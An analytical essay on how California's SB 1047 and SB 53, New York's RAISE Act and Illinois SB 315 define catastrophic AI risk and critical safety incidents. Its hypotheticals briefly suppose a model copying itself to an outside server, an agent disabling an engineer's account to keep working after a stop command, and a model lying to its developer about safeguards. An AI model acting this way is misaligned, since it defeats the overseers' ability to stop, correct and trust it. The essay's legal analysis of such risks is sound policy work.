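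Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore removed the general comparison and excluded harm caused by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". It admitted that this was imperfect, because the information might be online only because another advanced model had put it there, and because advanced AI would in effect gain some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites against liability for what their users post.

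The final exclusion was narrower, applying only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model. Instructions scattered across specialist journals might fail this test even though they are technically public.

### The text that passed

The California Legislature passed the final version on August 28 and 29, 2024. These are the main changes since April:

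| Element | April 16 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm |
| Link to the model | Someone could use the model to enable the harm | The model causes or materially enables the harm |
| Comparison | Significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model | Excludes harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
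| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million, where the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
| Autonomous conduct | $500 million, from conduct that would violate the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million, from conduct with limited oversight that would be a crime requiring at least gross negligence |
| Residual clause | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity |

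The Assembly committee replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" partly to tidy the drafting, since earlier drafts used both terms and defined critical harm by reference to hazardous capability. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. The change also affected the bill's substance. A model that can explain how to make nerve gas has a hazardous capability even if its safeguards never fail, but whether it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm depends on how good those safeguards are. The final text let developers take safeguards into account in testing.

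The final text broadened the cyberattack item by counting deaths, but it also required the model to play a more direct role. Under the April text, it was enough that someone could use the model to enable the attack. The final text required the model to carry out the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. General lessons in hacking would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether the item would cover a model that finds an unknown flaw in a power company's software but leaves the user to exploit it.

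The residual clause remained, with "threats" changed to "grave harms". Fewer harms depended on it by August, since the bill now named deadly cyberattacks, but it could still have applied to the radiological bomb or to a deadly accident that involved no crime. The harm had to affect "public safety and security", so discriminatory lending or a manipulated election would have been hard to fit under the clause, however much damage it did. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so it is uncertain whether sixty injuries at the water plant would have been enough.

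### What depended on the definition

SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53's disclosure rules by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Under the April version of the bill, a developer could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. This test was very demanding because the residual clause would have required the company to rule out dangers that nobody had named. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model would have had to assess that model.

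The final text required the developer, before training began, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

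The definition of critical harm also determined which incidents developers would have had to report. They would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about events such as the theft or escape of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a model doing something no user had requested, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A developer could therefore have had to report a model that copied itself onto rented hardware, even if no crime had been committed.

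Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. They applied only to violations that caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The membership of the proposed oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models, also reflected the bill's list of harms. One of its nine seats was for an expert in CBRN weapons and another for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

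### Arguments about the categories

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The committee replied that industry leaders and prominent academics had publicly warned of these same threats, and it quoted support for the bill from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. These warnings show that serious people held the fear, but they do little to show how likely any of the four harms was. Wiener made a more modest and more convincing argument that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, but that safety tests had found warning signs, so developers should test much larger models before releasing them.

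Other opponents objected that the definition was vague. Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that companies would face criminal liability for signing statements based on an ambiguous definition of critical harm. Chamber of Progress's complaint was exaggerated, since the harms had to be very large and the final text required only reasonable care. Context Fund's objection was stronger, because earlier drafts required officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and the residual clause gave them no fixed list of harms to check. The final text kept the signed statement but dropped the perjury penalty.

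Some of the bill's supporters worried about risks that the definition did not cover. Bengio spoke of risks "to democracies and public safety", but the bill covered only public safety. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees that warned of inequality, manipulation and misinformation as well as loss of control. The committee then presented SB 1047 as a framework for overseeing loss of control. Wiener acknowledged that the bill would "not address all of AI's risks and harms".

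### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29 without discussing any of the four items in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. By that standard, a small model that controls chemical dosing at a water plant deserves attention, although SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

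Newsom contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous month, which dealt with "specific, known risks". His message named current dangers including misinformation and deepfakes, threats to the democratic process, online privacy, disruption of the workforce and threats to critical infrastructure. SB 1047's definition omits most of these but includes critical infrastructure, so the distinction between known and speculative risks was less clear than the message implied.

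Newsom wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". This was a fair criticism of the computing threshold, since nobody had shown that serious danger begins at 10^26 operations. But it is hard to apply the same standard to the choice of risks and still act before a catastrophe. People have already made many deepfakes, so direct evidence about them is plentiful, but until an AI-assisted biological attack happens, evidence about one has to come mainly from tests and forecasts. SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to test for critical harms and record the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

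According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after the veto to propose a new approach. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, still listed weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime but omitted the residual clause.

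## California's SB 53

The working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. They did not endorse any bill, but by July 8 Wiener had amended SB 53 to include many of their recommendations. Newsom signed a narrower version on September 29.

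The group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, quotes the group's finding that evidence about loss of control, and about models helping novices with CBRN weapons, had grown even since its draft report in March. Some of this evidence came from the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that the group's report quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

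The committee presented SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a way to put the advice on marginal risk into law. This is only partly convincing. Comparing AI with search engines helps explain why the law covers expert help with weapons, but it doesn't show whether the threshold should be 50 casualties or 500. It also does little to explain why the law covers theft and extortion, which people were already able to commit before search engines existed.

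### How the definition fits together

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a very large harm and one of three kinds of conduct by the model, in a single incident. The harm must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. The conduct must be expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or listed crime carried out without human supervision, or evasion of human control.

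Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet the harm threshold and involve one of the three kinds of conduct. People sometimes read the conduct as enough by itself, so that any expert help with a weapon would pose a catastrophic risk, however little damage the weapon could do. Wiener's press release encourages this reading by giving "model-enabled CBRN threats, major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies must report, without mentioning the amount of harm. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, describes catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to mass casualties or substantial monetary damages, but leaves out what the model has to do. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the enacted text, correctly includes both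 parts.

A risk can meet the definition before anyone has been hurt. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server during a test, and a technician deletes the copy before it does any damage. The incident may still reveal a foreseeable risk that a later escape would kill people. If so, the developer's framework would have to cover that risk.

### The harm and its cause

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but SB 53 defines neither word. A foreseeable risk is normally one that a reasonable developer could anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to matter. This excludes freak chains of events, but it is unclear how a court would treat a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, told the committee in July that the phrase "materially likely" was vague. That phrase was not in the July definition, but the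 objection applies almost as well to "material".

The risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition covers dangers that exist before release. Even an unused model can pose a catastrophic risk if a thief could copy it from the company's servers and use it in an attack.

On a natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The act also uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere without defining either, so those terms will not help a court decide what "serious injury" means. It is unclear, for example, whether severe psychological harm would count.

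The California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible property", which probably includes data and cryptocurrency as well as buildings. If a cyberattack closes a port for a week, the ruined computers are damaged property, but the shipping companies' lost income may not be. Lost income can be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack, so an attack may have to cause more than $1 billion in total losses to meet the law's $1 billion threshold.

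SB 53 does not define "single incident" either. If someone releases a virus once and it kills people for two years, that is probably a single incident, because all the deaths follow from one act. The term less clearly covers an agent's theft of $2 million from each of 600 companies over several months, even though the total is $1.2 billion.

### The three kinds of conduct

For CBRN weapons, the model only has to assist a person, who can choose the target, buy the materials and carry out the attack. The help must be "expert-level", which most naturally means help a specialist could give, so a basic chemistry lesson would not qualify. The help can be with either creating or releasing the weapon, so the definition also covers a model that only helps an attacker release a weapon someone else made.

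The rule for cyberattacks and crimes is much narrower. The model itself must engage in the conduct, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The word "meaningful" suggests that approving every step without reading it does not count as oversight. The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property by lying. As in SB 1047, the test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. SB 53 omits SB 1047's reference to intent, recklessness and gross negligence, so a court would have to decide what mental state to assume.

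The crimes do not include arson or vandalism. If an unsupervised agent running a refinery's equipment deliberately starts a fire that causes $1 billion in damage but hurts nobody, this part of the definition probably does not apply. It might apply if the fire counted as a cyberattack. SB 53 does not define that term, but it would be strange to apply it to an agent using controls it had permission to use.

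The clause on evading control requires neither a weapon nor a crime, so it can cover many kinds of harm. Evading either the developer or the user is apparently enough, so a model that ignores its user's commands to stop would seem to qualify even if the developer could still shut it down. Chamber of Progress objected that, without technical criteria, a company could face investigation over what a model might do rather than what it had done. The criticism is reasonable, since it is unclear whether a model that keeps working for ten seconds after a stop command has evaded control. But because of the severity threshold, small lapses matter only if they point to a much larger danger.

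The definition thus treats misuse of a model differently depending on what people use it for. If a gang uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent, the definition can apply even if the gang controls the model throughout. It does not apply if the gang has the model find weaknesses in banks' software and write the malicious code while its members direct each stage, even if the attack does $5 billion of damage.

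There is a reasonable argument for treating cyberattacks differently from weapons. Security staff need the same help as attackers to find weaknesses so they can fix them, and many ordinary programs can assist in an attack. But the law could have covered models that give attackers exceptional help and left out routine help, as it does for weapons. Google DeepMind's first framework, for example, had a threshold for models that let an amateur carry out a severe cyberattack. SB 53's definition does not cover such an attack if the amateur stays in charge.

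### What the exclusions remove

The exclusion for information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" is the part of the definition closest to the working group's idea of marginal risk. It is in one way more lenient than the exclusion in SB 1047, which depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably find the information. Under SB 53, a paper in an obscure journal may be enough if anyone can read it. But SB 53 is stricter in requiring that the public information already exist in a similar form. If a model combines fragments from forty papers into one working set of instructions, the developer cannot easily argue that the instructions were already public.

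Because the exclusion applies only to information, it does not matter under SB 53 whether a person could have done the same thing as an unsupervised model. This avoids a problem with an early version of SB 1047, which might not have covered the stabbing robot.

The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the military uses a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation, for example, the developer does not have to treat the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk. Separately, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

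SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, since the definition of catastrophic risk already requires a material contribution. It may still reassure developers whose models are a minor part of someone else's product.

SB 53 does not count a fall in share value as property damage, but this rule does not seem to exclude the theft of the shares themselves. If an unsupervised agent transferred $1.5 billion of shares out of their owners' accounts, the owners would have lost property in the ordinary sense.

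### What changed between July and September

The definition changed a great deal in the two months before the bill passed.

| July 8 text | Enacted text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 people | More than 50 people | Adds smaller disasters |
| Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident | Removes harm that builds up over separate acts |
| Conducting or assisting in a cyberattack | Cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Removes attacks that people direct |
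| Crimes with "limited human intervention" | Crimes with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Removes crimes under light supervision |
| Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Removes arson, kidnapping and other felonies |
| Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models only | Removes models below 10^26 operations |

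The casualty figure and the list of crimes changed in committee in July. The committee included both changes in a set of "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" that Wiener had accepted. It did not explain either change or say who had asked for them. Halving the casualty figure was a substantive change, and the only one in the table that clearly broadened the definition.

The other changes, which appeared in the September 5 text, are better documented. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the committee that "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted "single incident" and vastly expanded the bill. They also objected that existing software could "assist in a cyberattack" or commit a crime with "limited human intervention". They suggested excluding blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, nonmaterial contributions, cyber threats and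 "federation operation", which may be a mistake for "federal operations".

The trade groups got much of what they asked for. The final text excludes public information, nonmaterial contributions and lawful federal activity, and it covers cyberattacks only when they are unsupervised. It still includes extortion and theft by false pretense. The committee said in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It did not match each amendment to a request, so the trade groups may not have been the only influence, but the amendments resemble their requests too closely to be a coincidence. The groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, mainly because of its revenue threshold, disclosure rules and penalties.

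The committee did not update its explanation of the definition to reflect these changes. In September it repeated its July argument that a frontier model can write malicious code and find vulnerabilities, work that once required a skilled computer scientist. This was a good reason to cover models that assist in cyberattacks, but by then the bill covered only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

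Legislators also removed the separate term "dangerous capability". The July definition referred to what a model had the capacity to do, while the enacted text refers to a model "doing" it. This simplified the bill, which trade groups had criticized for having three overlapping terms. But legislators also dropped a July amendment that would have required developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their own thresholds for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. The state would then have learned about a dangerous model before it hurt anyone.

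### The four critical safety incidents

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- death or bodily injury caused by the theft of a model's weights, or by unauthorized access or changes to them
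- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a loss of control over a model that kills or physically injures someone
- a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The items on stolen weights and loss of control do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a single injury is enough for either to apply. The July version of the bill also counted theft of weights that hurt nobody and loss of control that damaged property. Legislators removed these broader criteria in September as part of the concessions to opponents.

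The change to the item on stolen weights is hard to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft until someone is hurt as a result. By then the developer may be unable to tell that the attacker used its model. A report would be most useful on the day of the theft, when the authorities could still prepare.

The item on materialized risks is ambiguous about whether the harm itself must pass the threshold. Suppose an attacker uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain the outbreak after ten deaths. Read literally, the item probably doesn't cover these deaths, because the harm stayed below the threshold. But one could also argue that the risk was catastrophic from the start and that the ten deaths resulted from it. Courts must construe the act liberally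 to achieve its purposes, which favors the second reading.

The item on deception applies even if nobody is hurt. Wiener's press release gives the example of a model that lies, during routine testing, about how well its safeguards against helping with bioweapons are working. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of catastrophic harm, but not if it occurred in a test designed to provoke deception. Without this exception, researchers who run such tests would have to file a report whenever a model deceived them.

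The public can report incidents too, which follows the working group's advice to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Legislative staff estimated that the office's work under the act might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

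### The duties that use the definition

| Rule | Who must comply | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Covers ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and security; annual review; publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Basic facts about each new model; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
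| Summaries on internal use | Large frontier developers | Sent to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | Covers statements about catastrophic risk; for large developers, also statements about compliance with their frameworks |
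| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | No retaliation against safety staff; large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the Attorney General |
| Bar on local rules | Cities, counties and other local bodies | Covers rules adopted since January 1, 2025 |

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking either rule. The state would have to seek a remedy under another law. The July version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, for repeated violations that a large developer knew about and that endangered lives or created a catastrophic risk.

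The revenue threshold also goes against the working group's advice. The group cautioned against selecting developers by general characteristics such as size, because small companies can build powerful and potentially risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators nevertheless raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million in September. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update it by regulation, so the state can only issue annual recommendations for changing it.

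The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that companies still have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. These required documents limit how much a large developer can hide, but its executives may well become more cautious in interviews and blog posts, where they do not have to mention the subject.

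SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk slightly more broadly, referring to foundation models instead of frontier models, so an employee at a frontier developer can also report dangers from its smaller models. If the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Legislators removed contractors from these protections in September, which matters because developers often use outside experts to test their models for these dangers.

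SB 53 bars local rules that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a narrower definition of that risk leaves cities more room to regulate. San Francisco could not require developers to file a separate plan for bioweapons. It could probably still adopt a rule about dosing errors at water plants or about models that help human hackers, unless another law prevented it.

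### A chemical release

Suppose an attacker with no scientific training uses a frontier model to make a toxic gas, then releases it in a shopping center and injures sixty people. It does not matter that the attacker planned and carried out the attack, because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The developer would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, since companies have tested models for it for several years.

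It would have two better arguments. If most of the victims went home the same evening, 50 or fewer may have suffered a serious injury. If the attacker could have found nearly the same instructions on a public website, the exclusion for public information would apply.

If both arguments fail, the developer has to report the attack within 15 days of learning about its model's role, or within 24 hours if the attacker is still at large with more of the gas. According to Wiener's press release, SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", so the victims would have to sue under other law. A developer that had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time would owe no penalty under SB 53.

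### An unattended agent

Suppose a company leaves an agent running over a long weekend to reduce its computing costs, and the agent causes $1.2 billion of damage. Whether this is a catastrophic risk depends on how the damage happened:

- If the agent deletes customer records that it mistakenly considers redundant, the definition probably does not apply. The agent had permission to delete files, so this is an expensive mistake and not a cyberattack.
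- If the agent breaks into other companies' servers to use their computing power and destroys their data, it has committed a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The definition applies.
- If an engineer notices the deletions and orders the agent to stop, but the agent disables the engineer's account and continues, it has evaded its user's control. The definition applies to the damage that follows, even though the agent is only deleting its own company's files.

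In the last two cases, the developer could still dispute the amount. If $300 million of the loss is missed sales and a court decides that missed sales are not damage to property, the remaining $900 million falls below the threshold.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an employee on its wallet development team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September, another engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a fictitious company. On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers'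 systems. Nine days later, they triggered a script from one of those systems and began emptying the wallets.

The amount is far above SB 53's threshold. Binance reported about $2.85 billion in frozen assets, but even if it recovered all of that, the loss would still be more than $3 billion. The hackers made all the unauthorized transfers within about four hours, so the theft was probably a single incident despite the months of preparation. For the definition to apply, however, someone would also have to show that:

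- the AI tool used a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the published account does not establish
- the model's role in the takeover on October 20 materially contributed to the theft nine days later
- the model itself committed a cyberattack or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user
- the developer's work on the model created a foreseeable and material risk of such an event

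The main obstacle is the requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight. People deceived the engineers, used the AI tool and triggered the script. The Attorney General could argue that the hackers' supervision was not "meaningful" because its purpose was to cause harm. But "meaningful" more naturally describes how much control a person has, and SB 53 does not require that person to be honest or authorized. The Attorney General's argument would be stronger if logs showed that the hackers gave the tool a brief instruction and left it to break into the developers' systems by itself.

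One could also argue that the tool evaded the control of its user, Binance. That argument would hold if the model had ignored Binance's restrictions on its own. But if the hackers took over the tool, they were the ones who evaded Binance's control, and the model followed their instructions.

The July text would have made the Attorney General's case much easier. It covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", so the hackers' control over the tool would not have mattered. The Attorney General would still have had to show that a large developer made the model and that the model materially contributed to the theft.

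The enacted text does not require a developer to plan for or report a similar theft if people remain in charge of the attack. Many developers' frameworks cover the risk of a model helping with cyberattacks anyway. But SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so a company that broke a promise about human-directed hacking could argue that the promise was never part of the framework the Attorney General can enforce.

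## New York's RAISE Act and later American copies

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, took the term "critical harm" and some wording from SB 1047, but kept only two of the four items in that bill's definition. Nine months later, New York replaced the RAISE Act's definition with the one in SB 53.

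### The June 2025 definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) sets the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model must cause or materially enable the harm, in one of two ways:

- someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon
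- the model, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it

The crime has to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

The definition did not list cyberattacks separately. An agent that wiped a bank's servers by itself could have met the definition, because computer tampering is a crime in New York. If a gang used a model to plan and write its attack, the definition probably would not have covered it. The model might have aided a crime, but it would also have had to do so without meaningful human intervention, which is hard to argue when gang members are typing the requests.

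The range of crimes was much wider than the four in SB 53. It included arson, so an unsupervised agent that deliberately started a $1 billion refinery fire would have qualified. Like SB 1047, the bill did not explain how to establish intent or recklessness in a model. New York's penal law does not define "gross negligence" as a mental state. The nearest one it defines is "criminal negligence", and a court would probably have treated the two as equivalent.

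The bill mentioned loss of control in developers' duties but not in its definition of critical harm. A developer had to describe how it would check whether a model could evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also had to report a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event showed that this risk had grown. If a model at a water plant blocked its operators' commands and poisoned a city, the harm would have counted as critical harm only if the model's conduct amounted to a crime.

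The bill also had a special rule for harm that a person inflicts. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Nearly every weapons attack involves a person, and developers do not expect that releasing a chatbot will probably lead to a nerve gas attack. Courts often read such phrases more loosely in negligence cases, but developers would have had a respectable argument that most attacks did not count under the bill's weapons item.

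These details mattered because the bill required more than disclosure. Developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place and could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### The replacement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it in the next session. New York governors often sign bills this way, and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes these "chapter amendments" as an alternative to a veto. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that legislators then won a few additions.

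Hochul's signing memorandum objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit, since the bill referred to much of the penal law and left "appropriate" safeguards undefined. But California's definition also has gaps, and New York copied it without defining a serious injury, a single incident or a cyberattack.

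The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Hochul signed the bill on March 27, 2026, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Element | June 2025 bill | 2026 amendment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more | More than 50 | Broader |
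| Money | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property; a fall in share value does not count | Probably narrower |
| Number of incidents | No limit | Single incident | Narrower |
| Link to the developer | Causes or materially enables the harm, with an extra test if a person inflicts it | Materially contributes to the harm | Broader |
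| CBRN weapons | Creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | Only as crimes without meaningful human intervention | Named, but only without meaningful human oversight | Slightly broader |
| Other crimes | Any that require at least gross negligence, including aiding and soliciting | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Narrower |
| Loss of control | Not in the definition, only in the testing and reporting rules | Evading the control of the developer or user | Broader |
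| Public information | No exclusion | Excluded if available in similar form outside a foundation model | Narrower |

The item on evading control is the most important gain because it covers the model that locks out the water plant's operators, without requiring anyone to decide whether the model committed a crime. The lower casualty threshold also matters, since a gas attack that seriously injures sixty people would meet it but not the 2025 threshold. Dropping the extra test for harm inflicted by a person removes developers' best argument against the weapons item, although both versions let a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

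The change also narrowed New York's definition, which no longer covers the refinery fire, most other crimes against property, or harm that builds up over separate incidents. The new cyberattack item adds little, since an unsupervised attack would usually have counted as a crime under the old text, and an attack that people direct is still outside the definition.

The changes to the definition were a fairly even trade, but New York gave up much more in the duties. The amendment dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models and the requirement for appropriate safeguards. The 2025 bill would have made developers report stolen model weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas the amended act, like SB 53, requires a report only once the theft results in death or injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with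 California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### How New York uses California's definition

A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain much time by delaying a formal conclusion. New York also copied California's four categories of incident, so the range of incidents is no wider.

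Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for the office and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing this statement.

The office can make rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring more reports or publications, such as information about what happened after an incident. This could give the borrowed definition more practical effect than it has in California, though the office probably could not add new harms to the list by rule. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any recommended changes to the act. Those recommendations can cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's annual review of definitions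 leaves out.

New York's framework requirement is also a little stricter. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A vague statement of principles would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

### Illinois and the limits of identical wording

Illinois became the third state to adopt the definition when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds, three kinds of conduct and three exclusions as the laws in those states.

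Illinois legislators already had a broader bill to draw on. Introduced earlier in the Illinois General Assembly, it listed four routes to harm. The item on crimes resembled New York's 2025 text, but another item was simply "a cyber-attack", with no requirement that the AI model act unsupervised. Under that wording, a theft like the one from Binance might have qualified even if hackers had directed it throughout, although the bill also had a clause on harm inflicted by an intervening person.

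SB 315 instead adds to developers' duties. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its transparency duties, including its framework for catastrophic risk. The audit may therefore also not cover a danger outside the definition, such as the dosing error at the water plant.

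The same wording may still have different legal effects in different states. All three statutes list "assault", but the states define the crime differently. In New York, recklessly injuring someone can be assault. In California, recklessness alone is not enough. In Illinois, assault means putting someone in reasonable fear of being harmed, and the injury itself is battery, which SB 315 does not list. If an unsupervised model at a water plant ignored alarms for an hour and seriously injured sixty people, New York could plausibly argue that the same conduct by a human would be assault. California's argument would be weaker, and Illinois would have to persuade a court that its legislature meant "assault" in the everyday sense.

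### The case for copying

OpenAI calls this pattern "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, described the plan in a May interview with Politico, reproduced by the advocacy group Encode (2026). With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would get large states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* reports that the company later backed the Illinois bill.

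In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that differing state laws would be hard to enforce and would divert money from safety work, especially at smaller companies. Lehane says states should agree on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and avoid "policy creep" beyond them. Lehane adds that states lack the expertise and the access to classified information needed to manage national security risks.

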